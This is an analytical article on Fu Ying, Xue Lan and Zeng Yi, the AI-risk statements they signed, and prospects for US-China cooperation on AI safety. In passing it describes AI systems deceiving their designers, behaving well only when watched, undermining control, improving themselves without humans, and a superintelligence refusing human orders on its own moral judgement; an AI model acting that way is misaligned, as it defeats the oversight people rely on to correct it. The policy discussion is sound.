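# Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi on AI risk and US-China cooperation

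## Who the three are and how they are placed

Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are Chinese public figures who have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, and who want China and the United States to work together to prevent it. Fu is a former diplomat, Xue a scholar of public policy and Zeng an AI researcher. All three have worked for or advised the Chinese government, but none of them speaks for it. They are among the Chinese voices heard most often abroad on this subject.

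In their debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to human extinction. Much of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and what may come after them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead describes it, without a human benchmark, as a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across domains. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intelligence in all or nearly all respects. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, and often tests, advanced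 AI for dangers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

### Careers and posts

Fu Ying joined China's foreign ministry in 1978 and worked for years on Asian affairs. According to CISS's profile *FU Ying*, she worked with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992 and was posted to the embassy in Indonesia in 1997. She was later ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain. She served as vice foreign minister from 2009 to 2013, according to Peking University's profile *FU Ying* (2019), and then chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, until 2017. Singer and colleagues describe her as one of the highest-ranking women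 in the ministry's history.

Fu now works from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with a retired official's contacts but no state office. Her CISS profile still lists her as vice-chair of the legislature's foreign affairs committee, but that legislature's term ended in 2023. The author's note to her article *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which she wrote after September 2025, lists her state offices as former ones and gives her only current title as founding chair of CISS. The centre's director is another scholar, Da Wei.

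Xue Lan earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore. He helped run Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, the last ten years as dean. His research covers crisis management as well as science and technology policy, so he came to AI from studying how governments handle emergencies and new technologies.

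Xue holds more current posts than Fu. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), dated July, lists him as dean of Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme at Tsinghua with mostly foreign students, and of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. An article he published in October 2026 still gives the Schwarzman title. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and the University of Hong Kong introduced him at a 2026 conference as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Counsellor post is advisory and gives him no power to make decisions, but it gives him regular access to people who do.

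Zeng Yi is the only one of the three who builds AI systems. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, where he works on AI modelled on the brain. He is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Singer and colleagues compare it to an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, and it appears to test Chinese models for safety problems. He still held that post in November 2025, when he gave a lecture reported in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) also lists him as a member of the national AI governance committee, which Xue chairs, and as an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He also served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

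The three work in overlapping institutions. Xue sits on the academic committee of Fu's centre, according to CISS's *XUE Lan*. He also chairs the national committee on which Zeng sits. LCFI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Britain, has described Zeng as a chief scientist at Xue's institute. Because the three belong to one small circle centred roughly on Tsinghua, their agreement is weaker evidence of a broad Chinese consensus than it might look from abroad.

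### Between spokesman and critic

Chinese academics can have a fairly direct route to policymakers. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, describe them as main channels for policy ideas. They bring technical knowledge and news of foreign debates, and they often advise senior figures inside the Communist Party. Some contribute through standing bodies such as the national committee that Xue chairs, which drafts principles under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Academics also write policy papers for the government, and Da Wei, the director of CISS, has written hundreds.

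The party also influences universities. Their presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay close to national objectives. An adviser can press for more attention to a danger and suggest what to do about it, but presumably risks losing access by attacking the leadership in public.

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the position of people like Xue. On 14 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development. Guo replied that AI development concerns the common welfare of all humanity. Cao and Wu (2026) reported the exchange for the state news agency Xinhua under the headline *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* ("Foreign ministry: spreading an AI threat narrative is in no party's interest").

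Xue (2026) published *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (The Present State and Opportunities of Global AI Governance) just over three weeks later. He cites a similar American warning and treats it as a reason for concern. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears loss of control over frontier models and has called on companies to pause. He also points to Anthropic's model Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale without human help. He argues, in terms a foreign ministry spokesman would be unlikely to use, that such models make the world's lack of shared safety tests and standards "not an academic question but a question of survival".

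Yet the same article is loyal to Beijing and never criticizes it. Xue credits a speech that Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave in July 2026 with setting the direction for global AI governance. He accuses technologically leading countries, clearly meaning the United States, of presenting a technology blockade as governance. When Xue suggests something new, such as countries recognizing each other's safety tests, he presents it as a way to carry out what Xi has already proposed.

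In her article, Fu takes seriously the fear that AI may go beyond human understanding. She also presents China's record on AI governance as responsible and guided by Xi's thought, and she mentions no Chinese failings.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this is conviction and how much is diplomacy. Singer and colleagues judge that the group around Fu and Xue appears genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, but they call its view a minority position in a policy world that cares mostly about growth and competitiveness. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. A statement by Fu, Xue or Zeng is good evidence that an idea can be voiced near the centre of power in China, but much weaker evidence that the leadership has adopted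 it.

### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another problem, because the common Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and a translator has to pick one each time. In English, "safety" usually suggests freedom from accidents and unintended harm, while "security" suggests protection against enemies and intruders. On the bilingual cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a national standards committee called TC260, *anquan* becomes "Safety" in the title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

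Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change how a sentence is understood. Singer and colleagues reprint, in both languages, a Chinese appeal for international cooperation from February 2025. One item in the English version is a call for governments to improve "AI safety" and, a sentence later, to set up "international AI security research networks". The Chinese has *anquan* in both places. An English reader could easily think the networks are about hackers or national defence. If the second *anquan* were also translated as "safety", they would be groups of scientists studying how to keep AI systems reliable and controllable. That reading fits the rest of the item far better, since it includes a call for expert panels to identify and assess AI risks.

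The ambiguity can also make a policy, or a promise from a Chinese official or adviser, sound closer to Western safety work than it is. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their services. Singer and colleagues explain that these evaluations deal mainly with politically sensitive content, though "safety evaluation" may suggest a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

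### Principles and talks before 2023

All three worked on AI governance well before ChatGPT made it a popular subject. In 2019 Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. You On AI's *Yi Zeng*, a short online profile, describes the principles as placing the Confucian value of harmony beside the individual rights that Western frameworks stress.

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up its national committee on AI governance in February of the same year. The committee then issued eight principles of its own, which Fu lists. Under four of them, AI should be friendly to people, be fair, leave nobody out of its benefits and protect privacy. Three others are for the people in charge of AI, who should share responsibility, collaborate openly and adapt their rules quickly. The remaining principle is "safety and controllability".

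Most of these would fit in any corporate ethics code. "Safety and controllability" matters most for catastrophic risk, and it recurs in Fu's work. Also in 2019, she led the development of principles for AI in international relations, which included the idea that AI should be *anquan* and controllable. Singer and colleagues translate *anquan* there as "safe/secure", keeping both meanings.

In 2021 the national committee, chaired by Xue, went further in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues see this as the first significant appearance in Chinese policy of a concern that some of the country's scientists had held since the late 2010s. It put the idea in a Chinese government document two years before the best-known international statements on extinction risk, including the one-sentence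 CAIS statement of May 2023, which Zeng signed.

The norms were statements of principle, however, and the binding rules of those years covered other subjects. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio and video) in 2022. According to the Carnegie account, the government's immediate priority was to control what people see and read. Xue's committee had made human control of AI an official principle, but no regulation at the time required developers to show that their models would stay under human control.

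Before 2023, Fu's main effort was dialogue with Americans. In October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began a track two dialogue on AI and international security. In track two talks, experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments can explore ideas without committing anyone. A month later, Fu appeared on a panel in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By her own account, she asked whether the two countries could work together on the new technology or would end up using it to harm each other.

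The dialogue started with AI-enabled weapons. Participants discussed how to build international humanitarian law, which limits conduct in war, into these weapons, and whether to prohibit their use against civilian sites such as nuclear power plants and large dams. Fu reports that scholars on both sides agreed that governing these weapons, especially autonomous ones, is very important. That is a modest result, but she calls the progress encouraging given how far trust between the two countries had fallen.

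By June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds, about two a year, through a pandemic and three American presidencies. Each side has published interim research reports and three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues, who belong to the CISS project team. Kissinger and Schmidt had argued, in a book with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, that the two powers needed at least a shared strategic vocabulary. The need is clear from a word like *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

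Expert talks between the two countries have since widened. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes in the centre's 2026 report that track two meetings of recent years have also covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology, and confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to lower the risk of misreading each other. The talks do not bind either government, but they have produced a set of papers and a group of people in Beijing and Washington who know one another's arguments.

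At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models.

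## The dangers they describe and the statements they have signed

### One sentence on extinction

Five months before governments met at Bletchley, several hundred scientists, executives and public figures signed a blunter warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, counted more than 370 signatories at release, including three Chinese experts: Zeng Yi, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu, and he and Zhan both work at Tsinghua. The list later grew, and the Center for AI Safety also shows Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and Brian Tse, who heads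 the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Neither Fu nor Xue is among the several hundred names shown.

People who signed this sentence accepted that AI might wipe out humanity and that the world should take the possibility as seriously as nuclear war, but they endorsed no remedy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building frontier models. In China, who signed may have mattered more than what the sentence said. Singer and colleagues argue in their Carnegie Endowment study that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy by signing it and by appearing at Bletchley.

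### Petitions and joint statements

Zeng had already signed a more demanding text. In March 2023 an American nonprofit published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Zeng among the signatories. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, has an interest in showing that China would cooperate, but its claim is credible because Zeng defended the letter in an essay in June 2023.

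Fu, Xue and Zeng have all signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese, Western and other scientists. Ya-Qin Zhang started the meetings in 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Zeng as a signatory of the statements from the first three dialogues, and Fu and Xue as signatories of those from the second, third and fourth. Fu is listed without a title or employer, which is unusual on these lists and fits her being a retired official.

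Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Co-writing a paper is a stronger commitment than signing a petition, though with some two dozen authors it is hard to know which parts are his.

It is less certain whether Fu, Xue or Zeng signed two later texts. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, released a call to prohibit superintelligence, which soon had almost 65,000 signatures. The call lists Yao and Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, among its signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Ya-Qin Zhang. Neither mentions Fu, Xue or Zeng. The second text is the London Declaration, from the fifth dialogue in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders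 sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders.

| Text | Signed by | What signatories ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Zeng | At least six months without training models stronger than GPT-4 |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Zeng | Global priority for the risk of extinction |
| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | Zeng | Registration and independent audits of powerful models |
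| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | Fu, Xue, Zeng | Five red lines for AI systems, with international audits of national rules |
| Science paper, May 2024 | Xue, as co-author | Government powers to license or halt the most capable models |
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | Fu, Xue, Zeng | A convincing safety argument before release, and ways for states to check each other's claims |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Fu, Xue | Verifiable global red lines and an international body to coordinate them |
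| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None of the three confirmed | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | None of the three confirmed | Joint defence against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

### What a signature asks of governments

The dialogue statements go much further than the sentence on extinction. Zeng and his co-signatories wrote in the Oxford statement that AI may pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, "in the coming decades" (full text in Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They asked governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

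In Beijing the group turned to red lines, things no AI system should ever do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five. An AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things. Developers would bear the burden of proof.

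The enforcement clause is the surprising one for Chinese advisers to sign. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic AI rules met global standards. By signing, Fu, Xue and Zeng agreed, at least in principle, to let outsiders judge Chinese regulation.

Six months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), all three asked states to keep safety research apart from their wider rivalry. They proposed that developers of models above set thresholds submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They also proposed that states fund research into ways of verifying one another's claims and that, in the longer term, an international regime prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. No developer can yet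 write such a safety case for a system much more intelligent than its makers, so the requirement, read strictly, would ban such systems for now.

By July 2025, in Shanghai, the signatories were treating deception as a current problem rather than a future one. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at control. Participants presented both the Beijing and the Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' account, and the enthusiasm it describes falls well short of an official endorsement.

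The London statement deals mainly with people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") contains its text. The signatories forecast that terrorists and other private actors with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also wanted a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, to trigger testing and delay the release of dangerous models.

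The signatory lists are good evidence that Fu, Xue and Zeng accept catastrophic risk as a real possibility and want international limits on AI, although a consensus statement is a compromise and few signatories would defend every clause. Their own writing and remarks are a better guide to their reasons. Fu set out her levels of concern in Paris in February 2025, and Zeng and Xue have explained theirs in Chinese newspapers as well as abroad.

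### Zeng's case, from blind tools to superintelligence

Zeng's essay appeared on 4 June 2023 in Global Times, a party-owned newspaper. It is also available from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. Zeng describes two ways AI might threaten human survival. In the long term, superintelligence might see people the way people see ants, and many fear it would compete with humans for resources. He considers the short-term danger from AI that is not very intelligent more urgent.

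Zeng argues that present AI only seems to understand. It does not know what a human being is, or what life and death are, so it could take a step that threatens human survival without recognizing it, and people might not notice in time. It could also feed hostility and prejudice between people, or kill through autonomous weapons. On this view, extinction does not require AGI. But Zeng does not say what a system would have to control before its mistake could kill everyone, and a weapon that can kill people may be far from able to cause extinction.

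MIRI quotes Zeng's comparison with ants and dates it to a March 2024 interview. The quote appears to be another translation of a passage in the June 2023 essay, where Zeng immediately adds that short-term AI is the more pressing worry. Leaving out that remark makes him sound more preoccupied with superintelligence than he was at the time.

Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, and Global Times printed his text the following day. He said the risk of extinction exists in both the short and the long term. His reason for the long-term risk, as MIRI quotes him, was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought finding those reasons might take decades. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said at the same briefing that he wanted humanity to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

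He took that question further in an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in English in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*. He says AGI would still be a tool for processing information, while superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and many thoughts that people could not follow. He adds that its goals might differ from human values, and that even a small difference could end in catastrophe because its great abilities would amplify the difference.

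Zeng expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of giving models human values, to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like those rated highly. He does not explain why it would fail, but his earlier point suggests a reason. People cannot reliably rate conduct they do not understand, so they would end up rewarding whatever looked good to them.

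Zeng's emphasis has moved since 2023. He now thinks developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated cycles of attack, defence and evaluation, and he calls the alignment of superintelligence with human expectations the real challenge. Part of his argument depends on his definition of superintelligence, which includes consciousness, while the usual definition concerns ability alone. A system could surpass people at every task without feeling anything. The worries about amplified errors and unreliable ratings would still apply to it, but his proposed solution might not.

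### Whether morality would be safer than obedience

The proposed solution is for AI to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of only following values imposed from outside. This idea has some merit. People who write rules can cover only the situations they foresee, and a system far more intelligent than they are would meet others and could find gaps in the rules. If it cared about people, it would have a reason to protect them even where no rule applied. Zeng told the Security Council that such a reason was missing. The safety of an obedient system also depends on who gives it orders.

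None of this makes empathy easier to produce than obedience. Developers would still need some sign that training was working. If they cannot judge a superintelligence's conduct well enough to teach it to obey, it is hard to see how they could teach it compassion. They could let the system work out its own morality without a teacher, but then nobody would control what it learned. Zeng's point about small deviations also applies here, because an altruistic superintelligence that gave human freedom slightly too little weight could still do enormous harm.

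Checking the result would be even harder, because a system that cared about people and one that had learned to act as if it did could give identical answers in every test. The Venice signatories, including Zeng, conceded that testing provides only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". Developers can crudely test obedience by ordering a system to stop and seeing whether it does, although a deceptive system might comply only when it detected that it was being watched. Empathy has no equally simple test, and Zeng does not propose one in the interview.

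He calls this hope an "ideal vision" and does not rely on it alone. In a paper on existential risk, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for clear red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the people responsible for it. In People's Daily, Zeng advises slowing down and laying a foundation for safety first. The case for that advice is stronger if nobody knows how to give a superintelligence a conscience or tell whether it has one.

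### Xue on losing control

People's Daily interviewed Xue around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview. He divides the risks into three classes: misuse, including malicious use; loss of control, which he calls "the most concerning one"; and systemic risk, by which he means AI's effects on different parts of society. He says misuse and loss of control have already begun to emerge, while systemic effects are only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

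The Science paper that Xue co-wrote two years earlier opens with much the same three dangers, so he has held this view for at least two years and shares it with Western colleagues. The end of the interview suggests why he ranks loss of control highest, though he does not say so outright. He says that AI might enter a cycle of improving itself without human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would finally become. When the interviewer remarks that this would take people out of the loop, Xue replies that it is "a stage that must be avoided".

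The ranking makes sense on those terms. Authorities can take legal action against someone who misuses AI, and a society can adapt to lost jobs, however painfully. But once people can't stop a system, they can't correct their mistake either. Xue adds that earlier technologies gave societies decades or even a century to adjust, while AI can arrive "like a tsunami" and careful lawmaking is slow.

Xue's wording would allow a company to keep one engineer to approve each round of self-improvement, even if that engineer no longer understood the changes. People would still be involved, but nobody would know how capable the next model might be. The Beijing statement's red line is stricter because it requires both explicit approval and human assistance, though it does not require anyone to understand the changes either. When the interviewer asks whether a pause in development could work, Xue avoids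 a direct answer and describes the danger of self-improvement instead.

Xue and Zeng seem to disagree about the relationship between people and machines. Xue accepts the popular description of AI as a partner but insists that humanity must keep ultimate control, which he acknowledges is likely to be contentious. He also says that people must never delegate value judgements to AI. Zeng imagines a system with its own morality. Such a system would make value judgements all the time and might refuse a human order because of them. Xue is talking about AI in general and Zeng about superintelligence, so their positions may be compatible for now, but they would be much harder to reconcile if superintelligence arrived.

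### What they tell Chinese readers

The People's Daily interviews are the best evidence of what Xue and Zeng tell Chinese audiences. Zeng's essay and UN speech are weaker evidence because they circulated in English.

Neither man hides the danger from Chinese readers, but they describe it in milder terms. Zeng spoke of extinction at the UN. In the English excerpts from People's Daily he warns of "catastrophic consequences" and an "irreversible and perilous situation", though China Daily chose those excerpts and the Chinese original may be blunter. His interviewer was also willing to discuss superintelligence while an international petition was calling for a ban on it. Zeng said on a panel in Washington in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, a stronger claim than his February warning but one that follows from it. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG,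 later reported on the panel.

Xue signed the Beijing statement, which warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In People's Daily he talks about control and does not mention extinction. He surrounds that warning with praise for China, saying no other country is as proactive in guiding AI. He adds that there is little reason to expect more from the United States at present. At the Washington panel, by contrast, he complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented", a criticism that singles out no country.

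The gap is wider on remedies. In People's Daily, Zeng calls for an effective international institution and says that countries with advanced AI bear a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development. Xue recommends preparing in advance and defends a new international AI organisation that China initiated. Neither mentions the international audits of national rules that both had endorsed in Beijing in 2024, or says that Chinese developers should have to prove to outsiders that their models are safe. Two interviews are a small sample, and party editors had the final say over both. Still, a Chinese reader of these interviews would learn that AI might escape human control, but not that Xue and Zeng had signed a proposal to let foreigners judge whether China's safeguards were good enough.

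## Fu Ying at the Paris summit and the Chinese safety body launched there

### The panel with Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson

Fu Ying explained her own reasons for worrying about AI in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit, which France and India hosted on 10 and 11 February. The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, held a side event called "Governing in the Age of AI". Fu appeared in a session on the science of AI safety with Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, who had advised Joe Biden's administration on AI. She later gave a speech at a closed-door dinner.

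Accounts differ on the date of Fu's panel discussion. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025) and Zhao's South China Morning Post report, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, give Monday 10 February. But the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places it before the summit opened that Monday, and an editor's note in CISS's reprint of Fu's article gives Sunday 9 February. The earlier date looks more likely, since the BBC seems to have written its story before the summit began.

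Fu opened with a joke, thanking Bengio for his "very, very long" International AI Safety Report. She said the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and admitted that she had not finished it. According to the *AI Action Summit report* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, she suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read").

The report surveys the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. Britain asked Bengio to lead it after the Bletchley summit, and 96 experts worked on the first edition, which came out in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on its advisory panel, according to Singer and colleagues, so Fu was partly teasing a colleague. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations produced the second edition in February 2026, Liu and Yuan (2026) told readers at Fudan University in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety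 Report*. When the second edition was launched, Bengio told the news site Transformer that several concerns, including early signs of deception by AI models, had been "only theoretical until this year".

The BBC also quotes Fu as saying, "The Chinese move faster [than the west] but it's full of problems." She added that risky things happen when development is rapid, but gave no examples. Neither the Tsinghua CISS record nor her article contains the "full of problems" line. Both describe risks that have emerged as AI spreads and that Chinese regulators and companies are dealing with. The omission may be ordinary editing, but Fu was franker about China on stage than in print.

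### Three levels of concern

Fu (2025) turned her remarks into an article for the South China Morning Post, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, published on 12 February. The article follows nearly the same order as the CISS record. Fu says that people in China mostly think about AI safety on two levels, and adds a third of her own.

Fu starts with the risks of applying AI. AI is spreading quickly through Chinese finance, city management, health care and research, and this creates problems that need both regulation and technical fixes. The government drew on its experience of regulating the internet to write rules for AI, and some Chinese companies now specialise in AI safety. The application of AI is the area where China has the most regulation.

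Fu then turns to risks from future AI, where she is much less specific. She lists steps China has taken but does not describe how a future system might cause harm. The steps are its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called for testing systems according to their level of risk, its signature on the Bletchley Declaration, and a UN resolution of July 2024 that more than 140 countries supported. The resolution concerns capacity building, or helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI, so it has little to do with dangerous future systems.

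The two versions also differ on a key term. In the CISS record, China pays close attention to international discussions about "AGI risks", but in the article the discussions are about "the risks of generative AI". Generative AI includes any system that produces text, images or other content, such as the chatbots people were already using, so "AGI" fits better in a passage about the future. An editor may have misread the abbreviation, or someone may have preferred a tamer phrase. A reader who saw only the newspaper article would not know that Fu had probably raised AGI.

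Fu's third level is geopolitical interference. She argues that hostility between states makes the other dangers harder to manage, though it differs from them in kind, since a trade restriction does not make an AI system misbehave. She asks readers to picture a chart of the 2020s in which technological innovation rises ever more steeply while relations between China and the United States decline, with the two lines crossing just when humanity most needs to cooperate. Her worry is reasonable, because the need for agreement may be growing while the ability to reach it shrinks, but the point where the lines cross has no meaning, since the two can't be measured on one scale.

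She blames Washington for the falling line, citing years of American efforts to block China's technological progress. She also sees the two countries' strengths as potentially complementary. American companies lead in the "virtual world" of cutting-edge models and have enormous capital behind them, while China leads in the "real world" of applications, with its factories and vast market. She thinks combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI, though she concedes that many people see no prospect of it. Speaking to French journalists on 12 February, she complained that the United States insists on "strategic competition" and said AI should not serve hegemony, according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025).

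### If states stay at odds

In her best-known remark from Paris, Fu warned that if countries remain at odds and use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand." She said she had given Henry Kissinger the same warning in Beijing in 2019, when he asked how the Chinese saw AI safety.

The line does not appear in Fu's notes for her 2019 remarks, which CISS published in 2020. In the notes, she asks whether the two countries would cooperate and points out that Washington and Moscow agreed to restrain themselves only after several Cold War crises. That discussion took place on 21 November at the New Economy Forum. Bloomberg's *New Economy Forum* confirms the forum's dates and place. Her 2025 article mentions a different conference, the China Development Forum. She may have made the remark in conversation after her prepared text, or at another meeting. In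 the 2019 notes, she also reassures her audience that superintelligence was still far off, a point missing from her Paris remarks.

The warning also includes a promise, which is stronger in Zhao's report than in Fu's own article. In Zhao's report, China and the United States "can always find a way to control the machine" if they cooperate. Fu writes in her article only that they "should be able to", which is much easier to defend.

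Cooperation would help most with dangers that come from rivalry. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to cut safety tests short, and two militaries that do not talk might mistake a criminal's AI-enabled cyberattack for an act of war. Cooperation would also make it harder for terrorists and criminal groups to misuse AI, the subject of a March 2026 CISS report that grew out of talks with American and other experts in Munich. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, spoke at another Paris event that week. According to the Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he said that managing extreme risks such as loss of control depends more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology, while managing deepfakes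 and misinformation depends mainly on domestic rules. If he is right, Fu's argument is stronger for future AI than for the everyday applications she began with.

Other dangers would remain even if the two governments became friends. Researchers do not yet know how to control AI systems more capable than their makers, and a treaty would not change that. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained at the same event that companies and governments pursuing AGI were doing too little research on how to control it. Companies would still race against domestic competitors. Cooperation would also require a way to check compliance. In her later Horizons essay, Fu repeats a warning from Kissinger and his co-authors that AI programs, unlike physical weapons, can be made without leaving a trace. That applies less to frontier models, which take huge data centres to train,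 but it applies fully to copies of finished models.

Rivals could also stay safe separately if each kept strict control over its own systems, but this would be hard to sustain when each suspects the other of cutting corners. Fu therefore argues persuasively that hostility makes safety less likely, but much less persuasively that cooperation would be enough. Xiao Qian, her colleague at CISS, makes the more modest claim in a 2026 Foreign Policy article that dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can help the two countries manage shared risks and keep their competition from causing a crisis.

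### The dispute over open-source models

Fu and Bengio disagreed most openly about open-source models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. A few weeks before the panel, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful, low-cost open-source model, while most large American technology companies kept theirs closed.

Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find and fix its flaws. The BBC quotes her as saying that open source offers "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". In her article, she adds that openness fits a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit, though she accepts that openness carries risks.

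Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, but he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. Fu's article presents this as a concession about open-source architecture in general. He did not concede in either version that open release was safer overall.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after someone finds a flaw. Fu has a point about detection, because outside researchers can test an open model in ways that the maker of a closed one might not allow. But the maker of a closed model can fix or withdraw it for everyone at once, whereas people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the flawed version and strip out its safeguards. Even an open model is hard to understand, because its weights are billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

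Fu's position is also hard to reconcile with the Beijing red line on weapons of mass destruction, which she had signed in 2024, because nobody could recall an open model that crossed this line once a company had released it. The danger has grown since the panel. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports an evaluation in which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American systems in capability but far behind them in safety.

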